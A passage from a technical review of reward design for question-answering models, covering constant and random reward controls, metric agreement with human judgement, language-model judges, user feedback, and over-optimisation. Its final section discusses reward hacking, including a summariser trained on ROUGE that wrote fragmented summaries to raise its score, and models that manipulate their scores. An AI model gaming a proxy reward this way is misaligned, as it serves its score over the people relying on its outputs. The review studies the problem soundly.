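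The designs do support the general conclusion that the best reward for improving a metric need not be the metric itself. Xu and colleagues got a higher F1 by training on exact match than by training on F1, and Jayadas and colleagues got more exact matches by training on F1 than by training on exact match. These results don't contradict the theory, which describes a model that has reached the maximum expected exact match. None of these agents came near that maximum after a few hundred steps, so a reward that was easier to learn from could still produce a better score.

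Using exact match rather than plain F1 as the reward, or the reverse, changed average exact match by 0.9 to 3.4 points in the three studies that give figures. Other choices had effects of similar size. Xu and colleagues gained 1.9 points with the larger model when they stopped asking for written reasoning in the prompt, and Liu and colleagues gained 3.2 points when they replaced GRPO with its variant GDPO in the model they used to compare the rewards.

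## Experiments that replace the reward: does the gain come from the metric?

When a model's F1 rises after training on F1, the model may have learned from the reward which answers score well. Training may instead have made it more confident in answers it already favoured, an effect called sharpening, which could raise the score whatever the reward was. Researchers can test which explanation is right by repeating the training with a reward that does not depend on the answer, such as 1 for every answer or a coin toss. If the score rises just as much, the gain did not come from the metric.

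### How a constant reward can change a model

In theory, a constant reward should have no effect on average, because every model then has the same expected reward and the average gradient is zero. Individual updates are still nonzero unless a baseline cancels the reward.

Suppose a model with a single softmax gives "Denver Broncos" a probability of 0.9 and "Carolina Panthers" 0.1, and every answer earns a reward of 1. The logit for "Denver Broncos" moves by +0.1 when the model samples that answer and by −0.9 when it samples "Carolina Panthers". These changes cancel on average, but nine updates in ten favour the answer the model already prefers. In a short run, the model may never sample its less likely answers, and so it becomes more confident.

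### Constant rewards in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran this test on a German–English translation model. They first trained it on likelihood and then used REINFORCE, with the translation metric BLEU as the reward. Then they repeated the second stage with a reward of 1 for everything:

| Training | Test BLEU |
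|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 30.31 |
| Likelihood, then BLEU reward | 30.73 |
| Likelihood, then constant reward | 30.72 |

They measured sharpening, which they call the peakiness effect, by tracking the probability of the most likely next token, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the entropy of the distribution. Training on BLEU lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. The model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant from the reward to make its average zero. Subtracting such a constant normally speeds up REINFORCE, so they suspect that the gain came from sharpening. The experiment shows that a reward without information can produce the whole gain, but it does not prove that sharpening is the cause.

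A simulation by Choshen and colleagues suggests why the real reward added so little. They took next-token distributions from a trained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and gave the right token the highest reward. Within 100,000 steps, the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. When the translation model did not rank the right token first, the token was fourth or lower about half the time.

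Choshen and colleagues also object to a common form of minimum risk training. It rescales the probabilities of the sampled translations so that they add up to 1, and then maximises the expected reward over that sample alone. They prove with a small example that this need not maximise the true expected reward. Three outputs have probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, so the expected reward is

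$$R(\theta) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2,$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With samples of two, the method settles at about 0.295 instead. The cost here is tiny, since the expected reward falls only from 0.5625 to 0.5605, but nothing guarantees a small cost in general. A span reader that sums over every span avoids the problem.

### Where the reward did matter

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the earlier experiments left out standard parts of the method. They added a running-average baseline, rescaled the rewards so that some were negative, and varied the sampling temperature. They also compared two situations. In one, the model had already trained on the same dataset, a collection of translated talks. In the other, it had trained on a different dataset and had to adapt to the talks.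 The table gives average BLEU over three runs:

| Training | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On the new dataset, the constant reward sharpened the model more than any BLEU reward did. It more than doubled the average probability of the most likely token, but BLEU did not rise, and the average probability of the reference token fell by 0.12. Under the BLEU rewards, the reference token's average probability rose by 0.08 to 0.13, so sharpening can't explain these gains.

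The result on the familiar dataset is weaker evidence because the model hardly sharpened. The constant reward raised the top token's probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for the plain BLEU reward, so the run doesn't show whether sharpening would have helped. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also used other data and a smaller network, so they did not repeat the experiment that produced the 30.72. They suggest that the constant reward looked good in that experiment because a model has little to learn from feedback on data it has already trained on.

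F1-trained readers are in much the same position, because their developers used the same SQuAD questions for both losses. Moving a reader to a new dataset would not necessarily favour reward training either, because computing F1 requires reference answers, and a developer who has those can continue likelihood training. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer continued likelihood training on the new dataset, BLEU reached 29.38, higher than with any reward they tested.

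### Random rewards in mathematics

A constant reward has no effect under GRPO, because every advantage in the group is then zero. A random reward does change the model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, started at 49.4% and rose as follows:

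| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Part of the gain came from a tendency the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and these solutions were correct more often than the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama and OLMo models lacked a similarly useful tendency, and their accuracy mostly stayed level or fell with random rewards.

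The starting score may also have been too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, mentions a re-evaluation that put the score at 64.3%. From that baseline, the random reward added about 6.5 points and the correct reward about 14. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reward training should at least beat the score a model can reach through better prompting.

Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. When they then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only a correct reward produced steady improvement. This supports memorisation as a cause, but the correct reward was graded by numerical closeness,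 so it also carried more information than a right-or-wrong score.

Researchers disagree about how a random reward changes the model. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping. If each increase is limited to 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat under random rewards with two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient. With GRPO, accuracy rose on one random seed and fell on another.

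Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they turned it off. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, and they found similar gains in a Llama model distilled from a stronger one. The Llama result is weak evidence against memorisation, because they report that both the Llama base and the model that generated the distillation data showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

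Newer work shows that memorisation is an incomplete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on synthetic problems. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later. With answers from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5. Since the answers and rewards were identical in each comparison, the difference must come from the model being trained.

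A single run can be misleading. In the same experiment, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### What this implies for F1-trained readers

Sharpening is less likely to explain the gain in a span reader than in a translation model. If training only made a span reader's distribution more peaked, say by doubling every start and end score, the spans would keep the same order, so exact match and F1 wouldn't change. A translation model builds its output token by token and can't compare every possible sentence, so sharpening can change which translation the search finds. Reward training can change a span reader's answers only by changing how it ranks spans,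 but uninformative updates could also do this by accident because all questions share the same parameters.

DCN+ subtracts the greedy answer's score as a baseline, so a constant reward would cancel and leave only the likelihood loss. The DCN+ ablation without the mixed objective is therefore a constant-reward control, and it scored a point lower on F1 than the full model. The ablation does not rule out that random noise in the updates helped, for instance by reducing overfitting.

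The rival explanation is harder to rule out for the earlier Mnemonic Reader. Hu and colleagues trained it using REINFORCE without a baseline, when its answers already had an average F1 of about 0.8. A perfect sample therefore got a weight of 1, of which about 0.8 was in effect a constant reward. The gain of 0.4 F1 points was small enough that a constant reward might have produced it.

It is unclear how much of search agents' improvement over the untrained model depends on the metric. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding only the format improved general Qwen2.5 models too, and most search-agent experiments used that family. Jayadas and colleagues used a newer Qwen model, and much of what it learned was to finish with a valid answer. A reward for any well-formed answer might therefore reproduce part of its rise in exact match from 0.092 to about 0.3. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact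 match, F1 and a lenient score that accepts any answer containing the reference. All three depend on the right answer, so the comparison can show which reward works better, but not how much the agent would have improved without a reward for correctness.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published test of constant or random rewards on extractive question answering. It would be cheap to run. A researcher could train one reader on likelihood until it converges, then continue from that checkpoint in six ways, with the same number of steps and a learning rate tuned separately for each:

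| Continued training | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Extra training |
| Reward of 1 for every span | Sharpening through sampling |
| F1 scores shuffled between questions | Noise from varying rewards |
| F1 against the reader's own starting answer | Deliberate sharpening |
| Exact match with the reference | Information about correct answers |
| F1 against the reference | Partial credit as well |

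The reward runs would need to use plain REINFORCE without a baseline. The researcher should also select checkpoints using different questions from those used for the final scores.

If F1 against the reference beat the first four rewards, the gain would depend on information in the reward. If it also beat exact match, partial credit would be responsible, as Xiong and colleagues originally proposed. If F1 against the reader's own answer did just as well, sharpening would be enough to explain the gain.

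Ten runs of each would probably be enough to detect a gain as large as the one reported for DCN+. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, as estimated for the open-domain SQuAD system, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A one-point gain would then be clear, while a 0.4-point gain would be borderline.

A second version could compute expected F1 exactly by summing over all spans. A constant reward would then have zero gradient, so neither sampling noise nor accidental sharpening could contribute to the gain. If the gain survived, the researcher would need to compare expected F1 only with continued likelihood training, exact match and the model's own answers.

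## Comparisons with human judgement: what exact match and F1 miss

Nearly all the results so far are exact-match or F1 scores, so they can show whether training closed the loss-metric gap but not whether people would find the answers better. To measure the metric-quality gap, researchers collect answers from one or more models, ask people whether each answer is correct, and compare their judgements with the metric's scores.

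### Measuring agreement

The simplest figure is the share of answers on which the metric and the people agree. This share can be high by chance, for example when most answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that ask for lists, a language model and human graders agreed on 92.8% of list items, with a kappa of 0.793. Those two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

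For graded scores such as F1, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's $\rho$ does the same for their ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of item pairs that the two sets order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A high correlation does not guarantee agreement. If one grader always gives one mark less than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

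These figures also depend on which answers are included. Many studies leave out exact matches because their correctness is rarely in doubt, so they test the metrics only on the harder cases.

### Readers that select spans

Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, trained a BERT model on ROPES, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. They took 500 of its answers that did not match the reference exactly, and two of the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it captured the reference's information. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and F1 was 0.591.

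ROPES is a hard case for F1 because its questions usually offer two options that share words. When the reference was "tip B" and the model answered "tip A", the raters gave the lowest mark but F1 was 0.67, partly because normalisation deletes the "A". Chen and colleagues still consider F1 a reasonable metric for many span datasets. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) reports a Pearson correlation between F1 and human judgement of 0.60 on SQuAD and 0.37 on the open-domain version of Natural Questions, counting only pairs of answers that share words.

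For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), Bulian, Buck and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD answers that were not exact matches. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the model's answer. They accepted the answer if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference without adding anything misleading or superfluous. Two ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that exact match marks wrong.

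Bulian and colleagues then scored three readers on the whole development set. XLNet and Luke held second and first place on the SQuAD leaderboard at the time, while BiDAF was an older reader in 52nd place. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches a reference or if the raters accepted it:

| Reader | EM | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
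| BiDAF | 71.62 | 73.31 | 80.79 | 83.25 |
| XLNet | 88.60 | 86.63 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| Luke | 89.76 | 87.30 | 94.99 | 96.76 |

People accepted 41% of the BiDAF answers that exact match counts as wrong, and about 70% of those from the stronger models XLNet and Luke. So as a model improves, a larger share of its remaining "errors" are correct answers worded differently from the reference.

F1 with all references is within 3 points of the human score, and it tracks large improvements well but small ones less reliably. Both scores rose by 13.4 points from BiDAF to XLNet. Luke's F1 was 0.84 points higher than XLNet's, but its human score was only 0.09 points higher, well within the margin of error. A one-point F1 gain like the one reported for DCN+ therefore need not mean that people would accept more of the answers. DCN+ was a weaker model than XLNet, with more real mistakes left to correct, so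 its gain may have been more meaningful than Luke's.

The one-reference column matters because a model trained on F1 has only one reference answer per SQuAD question to learn from. Luke's F1 is 9.5 points below the human judgement with one reference, and 1.8 points below with all the references.

Bulian and colleagues also argue that F1 does not work as a gradual scale. They found a similar ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers across the non-zero F1 scores, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3. If an F1 of at least 0.5 counts as "correct", the metric agrees with people on 76% of the non-matching test answers, and tuning that threshold raises agreement to 83%. Some overlap is better than none, but finer differences in F1 are a poor guide to which answer is right, which weakens the case for using partial credit as a training signal.

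### Kinds of error

The next table gives F1 under the SQuAD rules for eight answers, none of which is an exact match. The answers with the changed year and the missing "not" are invented. The others come from Bulian and colleagues or from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023).

| Difference | Reference | Answer | F1 | Correct? |
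|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other units | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Name missing from the references | Peking | Jicheng | 0 | Yes |
| Extra detail | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Other phrasing | between 1881 and 1885 | Started in 1881 and finished in 1885 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Word already in the question | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
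| Lost detail | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| Changed year | between 1881 and 1885 | between 1881 and 1886 | 0.75 | No |
| Lost "not" | NP is not equal to co-NP | NP is equal to co-NP | 0.91 | No |

The two answers about 1881 respond to a question about when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished. A model trained on F1 alone would learn to give the wrong year rather than the correct sentence. If an answer and its reference each have $n$ words and differ in only one, the F1 is $(n-1)/n$, so a single wrong word lowers F1 less in a longer answer, even when the whole meaning depends on that word.

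Collecting more references corrects only some of these errors, because a new reference can raise an answer's F1 but never lower it. Adding "Jicheng" to the references for Beijing's former name would correct the score on that question, but no extra reference would lower the score of "NP is equal to co-NP".

A span reader copies a continuous stretch of the passage, so it can't make some of the errors in the table, such as dropping a "not" from the middle of a sentence or altering a year. It can still choose a wrong span that resembles the right one. For example, the passage about NP and co-NP also contains "P is not equal to NP", which has an F1 of 0.83 but answers a different question.

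### Models that write their own answers

Kamalloo and colleagues compared 12 systems on 301 questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions, for which a system gets no passage and must find the answer itself. Two of them judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced each one, and could use a search engine to check. They disagreed on 13.6%, which a third person settled. The table shows five of the systems:

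| System | How it answers | EM | F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Selects a span | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD | Writes text, after training on the task | 47.8 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| EMDR² | Writes text, after training on the task | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | Writes text | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | Writes text | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |

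DPR, the only purely extractive reader, scored 12.9 points lower on exact match than in human judgement, the smallest gap of any system. The gap was 15 to 22 points for the systems that were trained on the task and generate text, and 42 or 59 points for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022.

Exact match favours span readers because their answers, like the references, tend to be short phrases copied from Wikipedia. A language model may answer in a full sentence, write a date in another order or add an explanation. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a model names a game and says it "was released on September 8, 2010". With the reference "8 September 2010", that sentence has an F1 of 0.5 even though it contains every reference word. An open question also has more acceptable answers than a question about a given passage, because the model is not limited to one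 text's wording or level of detail.

Putting 64 examples in the prompt raised InstructGPT's exact match by 21.3 points but its accuracy as judged by people by only 4.4. Most of the exact-match gain came from learning the format of the reference answers. Training a search agent on exact match could have a similar effect, because the agent also starts as a general language model. Part of its improvement would then come from reformatting answers that people would already have accepted.

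Exact match also ranked the systems poorly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.23 with the human ranking, compared with 0.37 for F1. Of the 66 pairs of systems, it put 39 in the same order as people did and reversed 24. Without the two versions of InstructGPT, the correlation rose to about 0.66, so exact match ranked systems trained on the task fairly well against each other but poorly against a prompted language model.

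People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference, 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as lists, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. Another 14% were rejected because of faults in the data. For example, the reference answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group was "K'iche", but the correct answer was "Mestizos".

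*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still rates exact match's correlation with human judgement in extractive question answering as "very high" and F1's as "high". This is defensible for a strong model on SQuAD, since exact match agrees with human judges on about 92% of XLNet's answers when the exact matches are included. For InstructGPT prompted without examples, they agree on only 41%.

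### Equivalence models and language models as judges

One remedy is to train a model to imitate the human verdicts. Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT model, which they call BEM, on 9,090 of their ratings. Given the question, the reference and a new answer, BEM predicts whether people would accept the new answer. It predicted 89.7% of the test ratings correctly. Giving it the passage too slightly lowered its accuracy, perhaps because only 2–3% of the cases depended on the passage. In one such case, the question was who Tesla thought would run the world, the reference was "women", and the reading-comprehension model answered "Queen Bees", the passage's metaphor for women.

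Evidence on other datasets is mixed. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about images with one reference answer each, BEM agreed with people on 96% of answers, while exact match agreed on 68%. Exact match erred only by rejecting acceptable answers. *CFMatch* (2024) reports that models trained only on SQuAD ratings generalise poorly to other data, such as ROPES. Bulian and colleagues themselves found that BEM tends to accept answers that add specific details, which may be invented if a language model wrote the answer.

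A general language model can also judge answers without special training. Kamalloo and colleagues asked InstructGPT whether each answer was correct, given the question and a reference. Its ranking of the 12 systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking, compared with 0.70 for BEM. InstructGPT rejected only 149 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected.

However, it was too lenient with long answers. Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT gave 86 answers that people judged wrong, and 47 of them contained claims that annotators could not trace to a source. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT and BEM also ranked the version without examples above the version with 64, the opposite of the human ranking. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found that a GPT-3.5 judge was sensitive to the wording of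 its prompt and to extra context in an answer, and that it often rejected correct answers.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match, F1 and three language-model judges with two people's labels for answers to 200 questions, 50 from each of four datasets. On this small sample, all three judges correlated more strongly with the labels than exact match or F1 did. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, was the best judge, and a Mistral model with 7 billion was the weakest. One reading-comprehension model never matched a reference answer exactly, so its exact-match score was always zero and the correlation with the labels was undefined.

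*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 passed a stricter test based on kappa. Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 on the 1,994 items. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.756, which still counts as human-like under the study's criteria.

*ListQA* tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on list questions, which had troubled earlier judges. Human graders labelled 3,313 list items produced by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. The paper then computed an F1 that counts correct items instead of shared words, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the graders'. The two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.965, but the judge's was slightly lower for all three models. This judge was therefore a little too strict, whereas InstructGPT had been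 too lenient with long answers.

These results support using a model's judgement as a reward for search agents, at least for short factual answers with a reliable reference. But in the tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, the language-model judges did almost as badly as exact match when the reference was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

A correct answer can also fail to help the person who asked. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) reports a user study of systems that explain their answers, in which F1 correlated poorly with how well people performed when they worked with a system. One way to train a system for what users want is to use their feedback.

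### Simulated feedback from users

In *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) first trained a SpanBERT reader on a few labelled questions. The reader then answered a stream of new questions and learned from a reward for each answer. It used the REINFORCE update, except that it always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. Sampling lowered F1 on SQuAD from 80.0 to 73.6.

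A program simulated the user. It gave a reward of 1 if the answer had exactly the labelled start and end, and −0.1 otherwise. The simulated user was therefore stricter than exact match, because it rejected the right words in another place. The table shows F1 before and after feedback for readers that started with 64 or 1,024 labelled questions:

| Dataset | 64 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|
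| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 78.0 → 85.2 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 66.2 → 70.5 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 61.8 → 67.9 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 62.1 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 65.0 → 70.3 |

On SQuAD, 64 labels and simulated feedback brought the reader to within 11 points of full supervised training, which reached 92.3. But the results depended heavily on the dataset and the starting point. Gao and colleagues suggest that poor labels explain the failures. A program had matched answers to passages in TriviaQA and SearchQA, so the simulated user often rewarded or punished the wrong span. Randomly reversing 8% of the feedback barely hurt the successful runs, but reversing 20% could make learning fail for a reader that started with 64 labels.

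Feedback could also adapt a reader to a new dataset. Readers gained more than 2 points in 22 of 30 combinations of starting and target dataset. One reader trained on TriviaQA raised its F1 on HotpotQA from 0.2 to 73.

They also tried F1 as the reward, but it gave no stronger learning signal than the yes-or-no verdict. In the case they examined, about 85% of the reader's answers had an F1 of 0 or 1, and they saw similar patterns on all six datasets, so partial credit could affect only a small share of the updates. This is one more reason to expect a modest gain from rewarding a span reader with F1.

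### Feedback from real people

In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the simulated user with crowdworkers. Each worker chose a topic and an aspect of it, such as the death of Saladin, and asked a question without having seen the Wikipedia paragraph the model would use. The model either highlighted a span in the paragraph or reported that the paragraph did not contain the answer. The worker then marked the response correct, partially correct or wrong.

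The team used a fixed table to turn these verdicts into rewards of 1, 0.5 or −0.1 for each span. They rewarded the decision whether to answer separately, because a wrong span does not show whether the paragraph contained an answer. Wrongly reporting that there was no answer carried a 1-point penalty, because pilot studies had shown that readers did this too often.

The reader started with 512 labelled questions from SQuAD 2.0 and went through nine rounds of about 200 interactions each, with retraining after each round. Over 1,831 interactions, which cost $3,330 including the collection of test questions, the results changed as follows:

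| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Responses marked correct | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Responses marked wrong | 40.8% | 16.1% |
| F1 on 869 test questions | 39.2 | 66.6 |
| F1, questions with an answer in the paragraph | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| F1, questions without one | 12.5 | 74.1 |

F1 and the share of responses that people marked correct rose together, which suggests that F1 is a usable guide to large changes in an extractive reader. But the reader improved mostly at recognising questions that the paragraph could not answer. These made up 35–40% of the test questions, so they account for about 23 of the 27 points gained. The reader's choice of spans improved much less.

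To check whether users had learned to ask easier questions, Gao and colleagues deployed the original reader again in the last round, alongside the final one, without telling users which one they had. Users marked 47.9% of the original reader's responses correct, almost the same as in the first round, so the improvement came from the reader. Updating repeatedly also helped. With about 800 interactions, a reader updated over four rounds reached an F1 of 64.3, compared with 56.6 for one updated once.

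Human verdicts contain errors too. In a sample of 100 interactions from the first round, 18% of the feedback was wrong. Results after one round also varied considerably depending on which interactions were used for training. Across ten sets of 200 interactions, the standard deviation was 3.3 F1 points.

The crowdworkers were paid and cooperative, and they had no stake in the answers. Gao and colleagues point out that real users may not give feedback or check an answer carefully, and that some might try to sabotage the system. The workers could also check an answer only against the paragraph they were shown. The team later compared five versions of the system side by side, but none of them learned from F1, so the study does not show whether training on people's verdicts produces a better reader than training on F1. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question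 Answering* (2023), which uses feedback to choose among several trained readers, returned to simulated users.

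## Studies of optimising a proxy too hard

Researchers have mostly checked exact match and F1 against human judgement using models that were not trained on those scores. Training on a score changes which answers a model gives, so a score that tracked quality beforehand may stop doing so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) links this problem to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns a high score with outputs that people would not want.

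### How a good measure fails as a target

One cause is noise. Suppose that a score $P$ equals an answer's true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with a mean of zero. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed and $\mu$ is the average quality, the answers with score $p$ have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P = p] = \mu + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\,(p - \mu).$$

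If the noise in a score has the same variance as true quality, answers that score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points better. F1 contains some of this noise because it depends on how much text one annotator happened to mark. Selecting for a noisy score still raises quality, so this noise can't explain why a score would rise while quality falls.

A score can also fail on answers unlike the ones it was tested on. A lenient score that accepts any answer containing the reference works well for short answers, but a model trained on it could earn full marks by listing every name it found. F1 would give such a list a low score, but it gives a high score to a long answer with one wrong year.

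Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who call selection for noise "regressional" and failure outside the familiar range "extremal". A "causal" failure occurs when a score and quality are correlated only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In an "adversarial" failure, the model manipulates the score, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

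A score that ranks every answer correctly can still mislead training if the gaps between its values are wrong. Suppose people value "Denver Broncos" at 1, "champion Denver Broncos" at 0.5 and "Carolina Panthers" at 0. The answers' F1 scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, in the same order. One model always answers "champion Denver Broncos", and another answers "Denver Broncos" 60% of the time and "Carolina Panthers" 40% of the time. The second model's answers are worth more to people on average (0.6 against 0.5), but the first model has the higher average F1 (0.8 against 0.6).

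*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a general result proved by Skalse and colleagues (2022). Trivial cases aside, a proxy that cannot be hacked must rank all possible models exactly as the true reward does. Almost no practical metric meets that condition. However, the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it.

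### Translation and summarisation

Google's researchers tested for such harm when they built a neural translation system. They trained it on likelihood until it converged and then on a sentence-level version of BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports English-to-French results for combinations of eight models, which people who knew both languages rated from 0 to 6 on 500 sentences:

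| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, likelihood then BLEU reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained by training on the reward should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small, that the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match quality well. If the difference between two systems' ratings of a sentence has a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error over 500 sentences is 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have shown up. For English to German, BLEU did not improve on the test set, although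 it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set.

The damage was much clearer in summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a model that writes summaries of news articles. Its developers trained it on likelihood, then continued with self-critical training, the method used for DCN+, and the overlap score ROUGE-L as the reward. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it:

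| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-trained model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest ratings. Its summaries often broke into fragments towards the end. One about a Formula 1 race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. When the developers rewarded ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the model nearly always wrote up to the length limit and often stopped mid-sentence.

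A span reader can't fail in this way, and it has less room to raise its score with bad answers. A ROUGE-1 score of 41 is far from the maximum, so many bad summaries can score higher than a typical good one. A strong SQuAD reader already has an F1 above 90, and any answer that gets full marks on exact match is the same, after normalisation, as one a person gave. The risk is greater on hard questions, where the model can gain only partial credit.

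A metric's score can also fall while translations improve in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings, as the reward. BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94 for German to English and from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese to English. Human judges found that the new translations left out less of the meaning, though the gains in adequacy were uneven.

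### The curve of over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train a language model to score well on the reward model. Measuring the harm from too much of this training would take very many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.

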